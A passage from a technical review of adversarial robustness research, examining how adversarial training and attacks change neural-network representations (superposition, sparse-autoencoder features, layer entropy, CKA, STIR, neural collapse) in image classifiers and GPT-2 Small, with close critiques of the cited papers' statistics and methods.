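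To test this, Elimadi used the same design of 100 features and 20 hidden units, but multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. The ordinarily trained models dropped none at the two highest levels, so 20 hidden units were enough to represent all 100 features at those levels.

The size of the attack makes the exact match less surprising. The budget was 10% of the average input length, or about 0.9 at the highest sparsity level, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could erase or fabricate a weak feature with a fraction of the budget, so representing it had little benefit. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training, and left out the levels where the difference disappears.

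A further result is that the dropped features interfere more than the retained ones, but this is hard to interpret because the published formula multiplies W by its transpose in the order that compares hidden units, not features, with each other. The experiment does show that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing individually fragile features. This supports the prediction that superposition falls but weakens the case that overlap causes the fall.

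### Evidence from ImageNet classifiers

To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis took existing ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained sparse autoencoders on each of the four main stages. They standardised the activations first, which guards against differences in scale. They used reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition, reasoning that a layer with more overlapping features is harder to rebuild from a few of them. The more robust networks had lower reconstruction error whether the autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time.

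The researchers could think of no other change that would lower the error, but a change in the spread of the activations might. If most of a layer's variation lies along a few directions, an autoencoder can reconstruct it well with few features, whether or not the features overlap. Reconstruction error also doesn't measure the number of features per neuron. In addition, the paper misstates the widths of the networks' four stages as 256 to 2,048, which are the widths of the larger ResNet-50.

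The same paper tests whether attacks make more features active. On clean images, an average of 126 autoencoder features were active in the last stage. FGSM raised this to 128 and PGD to 351, 2.8 times the clean figure. In the first layer, FGSM had the larger effect, raising the number by 28%, compared with 12% for PGD. A correction dated 15 September 2025 reports that a bug in the plotting code had exaggerated the gap between clean and attacked images in the plot of these ratios. The paper's current text and plot use the smaller values. The correction does not affect the toy models or the reconstruction errors.

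The hypothesis predicts the increase under PGD if attackers disturb many features to reach the one they want. But an autoencoder may also need more features to represent any activation unlike those in its training data. Testing random noise that moves the activations equally far would help separate the two explanations.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in the ImageNet networks while holding everything else fixed. Their evidence from these networks shows only how reconstruction error changes with robustness, so it supports the prediction about adversarial training but does not show that superposition caused the original vulnerability.

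### Effective features after adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction with F, their count of effective features, which they computed from the entropy of the features' shares of sparse-autoencoder activation. They trained fully connected multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs) on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of small clothing pictures, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The tasks had 2 to 10 classes. The MLPs had 8 to 512 hidden units, the CNNs had 8 to 64 filters, and the ResNets were a quarter to twice the usual width.

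On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its value in an ordinarily trained network. On ten-class tasks, it reduced F by up to 60%, with the largest reductions in early layers. On three-class tasks, F often rose at a training budget of 0.1 but fell below its starting value at 0.3.

Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Networks with one hidden layer and only 8 units or filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, F fell by up to half in the first convolution and first stage, stayed steady in the middle, and grew up to fourfold in the last two stages. At a quarter of the normal width, F no longer grew in the last two stages and fell less in the early layers.

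The researchers report that under adversarial training, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network short of capacity prunes features. This is evidence against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. It doesn't rule out that attackers exploit interference, because a wide network might add features and still arrange them so that harmful overlaps shrink.

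F can also rise without superposition, which Bereska and colleagues define as having more effective features than neurons. If a layer went from 0.2 effective features per neuron to 0.8, F would quadruple, but the layer would still have fewer effective features than neurons. Their dictionary size capped F at four times the number of neurons, so any layer whose F grew fourfold must have started with no more effective features than neurons. The plots of the adversarial-training results show F relative to its starting value, so they can't be used to tell which layers crossed into superposition.

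The two-regime account may also explain the findings on ImageNet. A thousand-class task is demanding for a ResNet-18, so the account predicts that the network will lose features, which is consistent with the lower reconstruction errors that Gorton and Lewis found. Measuring F and reconstruction error on the same networks would show whether the two measures agree.

### What the slopes measure

Bereska and colleagues summarise each layer by fitting a straight line to F against the training budget, then dividing the slope by F at a budget of zero. A scaled slope of −2 means that F falls by 60% between budgets of 0 and 0.3. A straight line describes the three-class results poorly, because a rise in F followed by a fall can give a slope near zero.

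The experiments show how F changes with adversarial training, but they cannot show whether networks with lower F are harder to attack, because the horizontal axis is the training budget and the paper reports no attack success rates. A larger training budget does not guarantee a more robust network. If any of the networks with 8 units gave every image the same label, as some of Mądry and colleagues' small networks did, they would have lost features without learning a useful defence.

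The fits also pool clean and attacked images, and the attack used for the measurement gets stronger as the training budget increases. Suppose F on clean images stays at 100 for every network, while F on attacked images rises to 110, 120 and 130 at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The pooled average rises from 100 to 115, a slope of 0.5, even though F on clean images never changed. Pooling also adds data points without adding networks, which can make the slope look more certain than it is.

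The researchers weight each layer by its number of parameters to get one slope for the whole network. In a standard ResNet-18, the last two stages hold about 94% of the convolution weights, while the first convolution and first stage together hold just over 1%. The network-wide slope therefore mainly describes the layers where F grew. At a quarter width, this slope was close to zero even though the early layers still lost features.

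Across four sets of results, each step up in task difficulty lowered the slope by 0.745 (standard error 0.122, z = −6.14), while greater capacity raised it by 0.220 (standard error 0.037, z = 5.90). The evidence was stronger for CNNs (p < 0.02) than for comparable MLPs (p ≈ 0.09), and the researchers could not explain the difference.

Two other results do not add up as printed:

| Result | Reported | What the reported t value implies |
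|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST slope minus MNIST slope | −1.467 ± 0.156, t(7) = −2.405, p = 0.047 | Standard error of 0.61, not 0.156 |
| ResNet-18 slope against log width | 31.0 ± 2.0, t(2) = 15.7, p = 0.004, R² = 0.929 | R² of 0.992, not 0.929 |

For the comparison between datasets, the reported standard error of ±0.156 is probably a mistake. It would give a t value of about −9.4, whereas the reported t value, p value and effect size of −0.85 all fit eight paired comparisons. If those three figures are right, the difference is only just significant at the usual 5% level.

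For ResNet-18, the slope, standard error, t value and p value are consistent. In a regression with one predictor, R² equals t²/(t² + df), where df is the degrees of freedom, which gives 0.992 here. An R² of 0.929 would imply a t value of about 5.1 and a p value of about 0.04. The researchers weighted observations by their precision, so one R² may come from a weighted calculation and the other from an unweighted one.

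The larger problem is that the fit uses only four widths, which is why it has two degrees of freedom. The appendix lists eight width factors, from 1/16 to 8, but the fit covers only those from 1/4 to 2. Four points can show that wider networks gained more features, but they are too few to establish that the gain follows the logarithm of width or continues in larger networks.

### GPT-2 Small under attack

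Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, extended the question to a language model, GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter network that predicts the next token of a text. Elimadi continued training seven copies on the same billion tokens, one normally and six against a ten-step PGD attack on the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input. The attack could change each embedding by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length, and attacked text accounted for 20% or 50% of the loss.

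An altered embedding need not correspond to any real token, so resistance to this attack is different from resistance to altered prompts. Elimadi measured robustness by how much the attack raised the model's loss, which was 1.642 nats for the standard model and 0.362 nats for the most robust one. Four of the six robust models passed a check for gradient masking, which required the one-step and ten-step attacks to give losses within 0.10 nats of each other. The check cannot detect masking that defeats both attacks.

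The main comparison used a task on which all seven models were at least 99.4% accurate. The model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Elimadi trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of each model and counted the features active at the names and at the end of the sentence. The count was 1,612 for the standard model and 1,196 for the most robust one, which is 26% lower. The average count fell steadily across all seven models as robustness increased.

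The feature count agrees with the prediction that robust models use fewer features, but it does not measure superposition because it does not show how much the features overlap. It includes every feature that was active on at least one prompt, so a rare feature counts as much as a common one. It also covers only one layer and one kind of sentence.

Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower in the most robust model than in the standard one, but among the robust models it did not always fall as robustness increased. The model whose loss rose by 0.494 nats had a higher reconstruction error than the least robust of the six, whose loss rose by 0.655 nats. This weakens the case for treating small drops in reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, as the ImageNet study did.

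### The α-ReQ measure

Elimadi wanted a check that did not depend on a sparse autoencoder, and used α-ReQ, which describes how quickly the variances in a layer's covariance spectrum fall off. With the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, the method fits

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

as a straight line on logarithmic axes. A larger α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The fit used ranks 6 to 691 of GPT-2 Small's 768 eigenvalues, leaving out a few dominant directions at the top and near-noise at the bottom, and then averaged α over the layers.

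Mean α rose with robustness at every step, but only from 0.923 to 0.987. On the fitted line, the 100th eigenvalue is 11.9% of the 10th in the standard model and 10.3% in the most robust one. Elimadi also cites the participation ratio of the spectrum, which does not depend on a choice of ranks. It fell from 3.82 to 3.72 between the same two models, but showed no consistent trend among the six robust models.

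α-ReQ makes it less likely that the whole pattern is an artefact of the autoencoders. But like any summary of the covariance spectrum, it cannot detect superposition. The direction of the change may also be specific to this setting, since Ramesh and colleagues found the opposite in an image classifier.

### Circuit size and faithfulness

Fewer active features might also mean that a model uses less of its network to perform the task. Elimadi tested this by looking for circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. The method scores all 32,491 connections between GPT-2 Small's components, leaves the highest-scoring ones unchanged, and feeds the rest with activations from a sentence with the names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the original preference for the correct name that remains, where 0% matches the swapped sentence and 100% matches the full model.

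| Faithfulness | Connections, standard model | Connections, most robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed fewer connections only at 90% faithfulness and above, and at 70% it needed more. The change in features therefore did not make the circuit smaller at every faithfulness level, which is evidence against treating a feature count as a general measure of how simple a network's computation is. This result is not evidence about whether attackers exploit interference.

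The ratios at the top of the table are also fragile. With 1,000 connections, the robust model reached 91% faithfulness and the standard model 87%. Because the standard curve is so flat beyond that point, this four-point gap produces a fourfold difference in circuit size. The robust curve reached 97% at 2,000 connections, but dropped to 92% at 4,000 before rising to 98% at 8,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 95% as connections were added, the smallest qualifying circuits among the tested sizes would have 8,000 connections for the robust model and 16,000 for the standard one, a twofold difference instead of eightfold.

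All the robust models needed fewer connections than the standard model to reach 90% and 95% faithfulness. But these comparisons all used the same standard model, and each circuit search used the same 200 prompts without resampling. Elimadi also trained one standard and one robust model on a different collection of web text. The robust model again needed 2,000 connections for 95% faithfulness, but the standard one needed 8,000 instead of 16,000. The direction of the effect looks repeatable, but its size depends heavily on the choice of standard model and the circuit sizes tested.

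## How attacks change a network's internal response

A feature count or spectral entropy gives one figure for a whole network, usually computed from clean images. An attack changes the activations for one image at a time until the last layer picks the wrong class. Measures of that change should be more closely related to attack success than an average over clean data, although the relationship is weaker than it appears, partly because an attacker can often succeed without changing the measured quantity.

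### Layer entropy under universal perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many images. A targeted one makes the network assign them all to one class the attacker chose. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* traced the effect of such patterns through the layers of seven image classifiers. It measured the entropy of a layer's activations after softmax, which is low when a few units are much more active than the rest.

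In ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, the perturbation made little difference to the early layers. In the middle layers, entropy fell for some images, but clean and attacked images still overlapped. They separated clearly only in the deepest layers, where entropy was about 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for attacked ones. The last pooling layer has 2,048 units, so its maximum entropy is 7.62. Taking exponentials, the fall from 7.1 to 5.62 is equivalent to going from about 1,210 equally active units to about 276.

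The researchers also gave the network the perturbation alone as an input image. It produced low entropy in the deep layers, and the attacked images produced similar entropies. The researchers concluded that the perturbation contains a few dominant features that override the original picture.

Larger activations could explain part of the fall in softmax entropy, because entropy also drops when all the activations in a layer grow by the same factor. The paper cites earlier work in which universal adversarial patches produced unusually large activations in deep layers. But two defences that limit the size of those activations left the attack's success rate at 55.9% and 62.3%, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

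### Fine-tuning on low-entropy images

Democratic Training, the defence built on this finding, fine-tunes an existing network using at most 5% of its training data. For each image, an algorithm changes the pixels in small steps, within a budget, to lower the entropy of a deep layer. It does not need to know the attacker's target class. The network then learns to classify both versions correctly by minimising

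α · L(low-entropy image) + (1 − α) · L(clean image)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

Across the seven networks, the average success rate of targeted attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. An attack succeeded if the network gave the attacker's chosen label to an image from another class. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points.

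Fine-tuning on ordinary PGD examples with the same number of steps left the attack success rate at 45.5%, or 16.7% when the defender knew the target class. Adversarial training with TRADES did better than Democratic Training on attacked images, with 2.2% attack success and 81.6% accuracy, but it lost 11 points of accuracy on clean images.

The attacker made the original perturbations before the defence changed the networks. New perturbations made against the repaired networks succeeded 23.6% of the time on average and 40.9% of the time on the weakest network. Most of the protection therefore held against new attacks, but roughly a quarter of the initial reduction in attack success came from the original perturbations failing to transfer to the new weights.

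The paper also tested attacks that try to keep the layer's entropy high. These are the results on the original ResNet-50, where ρ is the weight the attacker gives to entropy:

| Weight on entropy, ρ | Layer entropy under attack | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.62 | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 75.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.43 | 56.8% |

With ρ at 0.5, the attacker removed almost all of the drop in entropy, and the attack's success rate fell by only half a point. These attacks often lower layer entropy, but they can therefore succeed without doing so, and a detector that relied on low entropy would miss an attacker who knew about it.

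Entropy-preserving attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on the repaired ResNet-50, but this rate probably understates the network's vulnerability. In the same test, the ordinary attack (ρ = 0) succeeded 0.1% of the time, whereas new perturbations made against the repaired network succeeded 11.5% of the time. The attacker most likely made the entropy-preserving perturbations on the original network too, rather than on the repaired one.

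The attacker's aim matters too. Untargeted universal perturbations, which only have to change the prediction, succeeded on 90.7% of images. In VGG19, another ImageNet classifier, the layer entropies of attacked and clean images were not clearly separated. Democratic Training cut the success rate of untargeted attacks only to 30.0%.

### Confident mistakes

On clean images, a confident prediction is usually correct. In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) grouped images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by output entropy. The error rate rose with entropy for clean images, but for PGD images it was high even when entropy was very low.

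They also compared several attacks at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and found that attacks that caused a larger loss produced lower output entropy. Some of this correlation is arithmetic. Suppose there are two classes, and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one:

| Probability of the correct class | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Output entropy | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

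With two classes, once the wrong class is ahead, raising the loss must lower the entropy. With more classes, this doesn't always hold, because the remaining probability can spread over several wrong answers. An attack such as DeepFool, which searches for a small change that just crosses the decision boundary, leaves the network less certain.

Low output entropy alone cannot identify an attack, because clean images also produce it. Ma and colleagues therefore propose a defence that also uses a self-supervised task, such as reconstructing the image or giving the same prediction after a rotation. The defence accepts an image as clean if both the output entropy and the loss on this task are low. Otherwise it alters the image, first to raise the output entropy and undo the false confidence, then to lower the entropy again. Unlike training for high output entropy, this does not change the network's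 weights.

On CIFAR-10, adding the two steps to an existing method for cleaning images raised ResNet-18's accuracy under the most damaging of seven attacks from 51.0% to 58.3%. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 84.1% to 78.8%. Accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 70.4% to 70.5%.

### High entropy on clean data, low entropy under attack

A network with high entropy on clean images can have low entropy under attack, because an average over clean images reflects only the activations those images produce. Suppose four units are equally active on a clean image. Their softmax entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, which is the maximum for four units. If an attack raises one unit's activation by 3, the entropy falls to 0.53.

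An attacker can raise a class score by strongly activating only a few units, because the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of activations. With equal weights, raising one unit by 3 has the same effect on the score as raising 100 units by 0.03 each. Even if a network spreads its evidence for a class over many units on ordinary photographs, a signal concentrated in a few units may still produce the same classification.

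An attack can also make more features active while lowering the entropy. In the ImageNet classifiers that Gorton and Lewis studied, PGD nearly tripled the number of active sparse-autoencoder features in the last stage. The count can rise even when a few features dominate, because it gives a barely active feature the same weight as a dominant one. Suppose a clean image activates ten features equally, which gives an entropy of 2.30. If an attack leaves one feature with 80% of the activation and divides the rest equally among 100 others, the count rises from 10 to 101 while the entropy falls to 1.42.

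Gorton and Lewis counted sparse-autoencoder features under attacks made for individual images, whereas Democratic Training computed entropy over units under universal attacks. These results don't show whether the same attack would raise one measure and lower the other in the same network.

### Displacement, maximum mean discrepancy and neighbour recovery

Entropy summarises the activations without recording which units produced them. If an attack silences one unit and activates another equally strongly, the entropy stays the same even though the representation has changed. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* used three measures that compare the positions of clean and attacked representations.

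Displacement is the average distance an attack moves an image's representation, divided by the typical distance between clean images:

d = (average of ‖hᵢ − h′ᵢ‖) / (median of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖)

Here hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the clean and attacked representations of image i, and hⱼ is the clean representation of another image. If an attack moves representations by 2 on average and the median distance between clean representations is 20, displacement is 0.1. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant doesn't change displacement, and it doesn't change the network's robustness if the next layer reverses the scaling. Rescaling a single neuron, however, can change displacement.

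Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the clean and attacked representations as two clouds of points, without matching individual images:

MMD² = average k(h, h) + average k(h′, h′) − 2 · average k(h, h′)

The averages run over all pairs of points, within each cloud for the first two terms and between the clouds for the third. The function k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²) is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones, with γ set from the median distance. MMD is zero if the clouds coincide, so it would miss an attack that swapped the representations of cats and dogs, even though displacement would be large and every prediction would be wrong.

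The researchers used a permutation test to judge the size of the MMD. The test shuffles the labels "clean" and "attacked" 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. A small perturbation can produce a high p-value even when it changes the representations, because the real groups contain the same images while each shuffle divides them unevenly.

Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among the ten nearest clean images. It measures whether an image stays in its original neighbourhood, but it also depends on how crowded that neighbourhood is. In a tight cluster of one class, a small movement can leave ten other clean images closer to the attacked image than its own clean version, even if the attacked image is no closer to another class.

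Calculating displacement and neighbour recovery requires the clean version of each attacked image. The paper suggests using shifts in geometry to detect attacks, but a system that receives an unfamiliar image has no clean copy to compare it with.

### The 48-network study

The researchers trained small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Each network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units, and they took their measurements from the second. They trained 45 networks adversarially, using three kinds of single-step attack, five budgets per attack (2/255 to 32/255 for FGSM) and three random seeds per budget. They trained another three networks normally.

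The three attacks differ in how they scale the gradient. FGSM changes every pixel by ε, stopping at black or white. The ℓ2 attack scales the gradient to a chosen length. The ℓ∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry before multiplying by ε, so only the most sensitive pixel gets the full change and most pixels get much less.

The paper measures robustness by the accuracy gap, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. Networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack had the smallest gap when each network faced the attack it was trained on. But at the three highest budgets, they had the largest average displacement of the adversarially trained networks (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.77, 0.55 and 0.30). The researchers concluded that defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry.

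The comparison is unequal. The accuracy gap covers only each network's own attack, while the displacement is an average over all three. The order of the defences changes when all networks face the same attacks, as these results at the highest budget show:

| Training | Gap on own attack | Gap under FGSM | Mean gap over three attacks | Displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.299 | 0.206 |
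| ℓ∞ attack | 0.173 | 0.721 | 0.520 | 0.300 |
| None | not applicable | 0.856 | 0.679 | 0.414 |

Under FGSM, accuracy and displacement rank the three in the same order. Dividing each accuracy gap by clean accuracy gives attack success rates of 38%, 79% and 96%, also in that order. The ℓ2-trained networks fit this pattern too, with an average displacement between those of the other two defences and a mean accuracy gap of 0.316. The mean gaps also follow the order of displacement at the next two budgets. When both measures use the same attacks, the results therefore contradict the claim that their rankings are opposite.

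The ℓ∞-trained networks did well on their own attack because that attack was weak. At the middle budget, both FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack had an ε of 8/255, but FGSM changed the input by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.67, compared with 0.16 for the ℓ∞ attack. The undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. A network trained on the weaker attack had less to resist and learned less from it. The paper itself attributes the disagreement in rankings to the choice of evaluation attack.

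Each defence still reduces displacement and the accuracy gap by different amounts. At the highest budget, training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced displacement under FGSM by 28% but the accuracy gap by only 16%. FGSM training reduced displacement by 50% and the gap by 62%. A prediction changes only when a representation crosses a decision boundary, so a moderate reduction in displacement may prevent many misclassifications or almost none, depending on how far the representations were from the boundary.

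### The three-dimensional embedding

The researchers computed the main displacement figures after compressing the 64-unit layer into three dimensions with M-PHATE, a visualisation method that builds a graph linking similar images and arranges the points to reflect paths through it. They also linked each clean image to its attacked copy, with a weight of exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance between the two and σ is the average of those distances in that network.

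This choice hides some of the movement the study was meant to measure. If one network's attacked images all move twice as far as another's, σ also doubles, so the links between clean and attacked images have the same weights in both networks. Distances in the final embedding can still differ, because they also depend on the links between different images.

Neighbour recovery depends heavily on the embedding. For the undefended network under FGSM at the second-highest budget, it was 0.87 in the original 64 dimensions but 0.25 in three. Most attacked images were still near their clean versions in the layer itself, so the three-dimensional figure exaggerates how thoroughly the attack disrupted their neighbourhoods.

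The study also tested only single-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks can learn to resist large FGSM perturbations yet have no robustness to PGD. The FGSM-trained networks' low displacement and small accuracy gap may therefore both overstate their robustness. A stronger attack might increase both measures, and they might still agree.

### Comparing two networks with CKA

Researchers can also test whether adversarial training leads different networks to similar hidden representations. The networks' neurons have no shared order, so comparing activation 17 in one network with activation 17 in another is meaningless. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by measuring how similar the activations for different images are to one another within a layer of each network, then comparing those similarities between the two layers.

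Let R and R′ be tables of activations with one row per image and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. If each layer has only one neuron, CKA is the square of the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a CKA of 0.81.

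Reordering the neurons, rotating the representation or multiplying the whole layer by a constant does not change CKA, but scaling a single neuron does. For a layer with two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, multiplying one by 10 lowers the layer's CKA with the original from 1 to 0.71, even if the next layer reverses the scaling. CKA therefore fails the same rescaling test as the entropy of the covariance spectrum.

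Jones and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with different architectures have very similar representations, while standard classifiers do not. They proposed that robustness restricts networks so strongly that studying one robust network could reveal how others work. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested this idea in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), using networks trained with ℓ2 perturbation budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10.

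They used CKA and three other measures. One finds the rotation that best aligns two representations, another compares each image's ten nearest neighbours, and the last compares the shapes that the points form. On ImageNet, similarity between networks rose with the training budget on all four measures, so the result of Jones and colleagues was not specific to CKA. On ordinary images from the other two datasets, only the nearest-neighbour measure correlated significantly with robustness.

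Although their representations were similar, pairs of networks agreed on the class of fewer clean images as the training budget rose. Lower clean accuracy could account for some of this, since networks that make more mistakes can disagree in more ways. But when the researchers replaced the last layer of the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained linear classifier, agreement rose above that of standard networks, even though accuracy fell. The original last layers had evidently learned to classify similar representations differently.

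Surprisingly, on the three measures that compare whole representations, pairs of networks represented the images they disagreed on more similarly than those they agreed on. High similarity is therefore a poor guide to which predictions two networks will share, and an even poorer guide to whether an attack on one will work on the other.

### Shared invariances

CKA compares how two networks represent a fixed set of images, but not how they respond when those images change. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, argue that robustness depends on these responses. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's representation almost the same. Their measure, STIR, tests whether a second network shares the invariances of the first:

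1. Take a set of images and record the first network's representations of them.
2. For each image, start from random pixels and use gradient descent to find a different input with nearly the same representation in the first network.
3. Run the original images and the new inputs through the second network.
4. Compute the CKA between the second network's two sets of representations.

If the second network shares the first one's invariances, it represents the new inputs much as it represents the originals, and STIR is close to 1. The score can change when the networks swap roles. The table gives the scores in both directions for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights.

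| Pair | CKA | STIR, in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard networks | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 |
| Two adversarially trained networks | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 |

The standard pair is slightly more similar than the adversarially trained pair when measured by CKA, but much less similar when measured by STIR. The networks' predictions on the new inputs support the STIR result, because the adversarially trained pair agreed on about 90% of them and the standard pair on only 52% and 35%.

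Klabunde and colleagues found a similar pattern with a related method that starts from a photograph of another class instead of random pixels. As the training budget rose, different networks' representations of the altered images became more alike on all three datasets, and their predictions became more alike on two of them, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that adversarial training stops networks from relying on patterns specific to one set of weights, so an input made to match a robust network's representation has to contain features that other robust networks can also detect.

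Nanda and colleagues also searched for inputs that kept the first network's representation close to its representation of the original input while moving the second network's as far away as possible. STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two adversarially trained networks. These inputs can look nothing like the original, so they are not adversarial examples within a small budget, but they show that two robust networks can share most invariances found by an ordinary search and still respond very differently in the worst case.

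STIR also does not measure attack success. A network that gives every input the same representation shares all the invariances of every other network but is useless as a classifier.

### Neural collapse

Late in ordinary training, a classifier's last hidden layer can settle into an arrangement called neural collapse. Activations for images of the same class gather around their average. The class averages lie at equal distances from their overall centre, with equal angles between them (about 96 degrees for ten classes), and the output layer's weights line up with these averages. The network then effectively assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

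A network can be easy to attack even if its hidden layer maps clean images to perfectly compact classes with wide gaps between them. The size of the pixel change an attacker needs depends on both the distance to the boundary in the hidden layer and the network's gain, which is how far the hidden activations move for a given change in the pixels. If the gain is high, a small change to the pixels can be enough to cross a wide gap.

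*CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) adds a training penalty that keeps each class compact relative to the distance between classes. The method is meant to improve learning from a limited number of labelled images, and clean accuracy rose by about 1.8 points in the paper's main experiments. In the paper's earlier experiments, networks trained this way had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Ren and colleagues had credited compact classes with improving robustness, but they tested this claim only with FGSM.

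Adversarial training seems to preserve the arrangement under attack. Alqithami summarises work by Su and colleagues, who found that small perturbations break up the regular pattern in standard networks, while in robust networks the clean and attacked images form aligned patterns. Examining only the arrangement of clean images would therefore miss this difference. Comparing it with the arrangement of attacked images could reveal it, but that requires running the attack.

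### Attacks that begin in a hidden layer

An adversarially trained network can resist changes to its input and still be fragile if an attacker changes the activations of an intermediate layer directly. Suppose the layers before it shrink every input change to a tenth of its length. An attack limited to an input change of length 1 can then move the intermediate activations by at most 0.1. If the nearest decision boundary in that layer is 0.15 away, the network resists every such attack. But directly moving the activations just over 0.15 toward the boundary would flip the network's answer. If clean images typically lie 10 apart in that layer, this change is only about 1.5% of the distance between them.

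Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers the gain from the input to the last hidden layer. This protects against perturbations to the input, but not against perturbations applied directly to the last hidden layer's activations. For ordinary image classifiers this is not a practical weakness, because an attacker who controls only the pixels cannot produce those activations within the perturbation budget.

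Displacement measures only the movements that an input attack can cause, so it would be low in this example. The same network could still rank as fragile in a test that adds equal amounts of noise to each network's hidden layer. Both results would be correct, but only displacement would be relevant to robustness to altered images.

### A vision transformer before and after robust fine-tuning

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made the "adversarial" images by blurring photographs or adding random Gaussian noise. They did not use an attack, which would search for the change that most reduces the network's accuracy. With these images, the network seemed to become more robust without much change in its features.

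Researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer separately on each type of corruption, using 10,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3% after training with the strongest blur. Training on blur gave little or no protection against noise, and vice versa. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the next-to-last transformer layer. They measured the cosine similarity between the feature activations for a clean image and for its blurred copy. The distribution of similarities was almost the same before and after fine-tuning on blurred images, so the network had become better at classifying blurred images without representing them much more like clean ones.

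The similarity measure compares two versions of an image within one network, so fine-tuning could replace many features without changing the similarity. Fine-tuning could also change how the last layers use the features. The correct class became the leading prediction at an earlier layer after fine-tuning, which shows that some of the internal processing had changed.

The researchers also measured how widely the transformer's attention spreads over an image. Attention weights are real probabilities, so their entropy is well defined, but the researchers interpret it inconsistently. They take a negative difference between blurred and clean images to mean that attention is more concentrated on the blurred ones, then explain a high positive difference the same way. The direction of the effect is therefore unclear.

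## Whether a correlation with attack success carries over

An activation-level measure can help estimate robustness only if its relation to attack success holds in networks other than the ones researchers studied to find it. Some relations hold within one training run but fail across architectures, and others depend on the attack. The size of a correlation does not show whether either problem applies.

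### Checkpoints, networks and images

The meaning of a correlation depends on what each data point stands for. In Sperl and Böttinger's LeNet-5 experiment, each point was a checkpoint, a copy of one network saved during training. A correlation across checkpoints can help predict when robustness will rise or collapse in a similar run, which would be useful for deciding when to stop training. But it does not show that the measure can identify the more robust of two finished networks.

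Researchers need a correlation across separately trained networks to choose between finished networks, and a correlation across images to predict which images an attack will fool. The two correlations can have opposite signs. For example, the images with the lowest entropy could be the easiest to attack within every network, even if the networks with the lowest average entropy were the hardest to attack.

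The choice of data point also determines the sample size. Testing 1,000 images on each of five networks gives 5,000 results about images but only five about networks. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation in either direction has to be stronger than 0.88 with five networks, but only 0.44 with 20.

### Shared trends over training

Steady drift alone can make unrelated quantities correlate strongly. Suppose researchers save 40 checkpoints. One quantity rises by 1 from each checkpoint to the next, another falls by 1, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between the two quantities is about −0.94.

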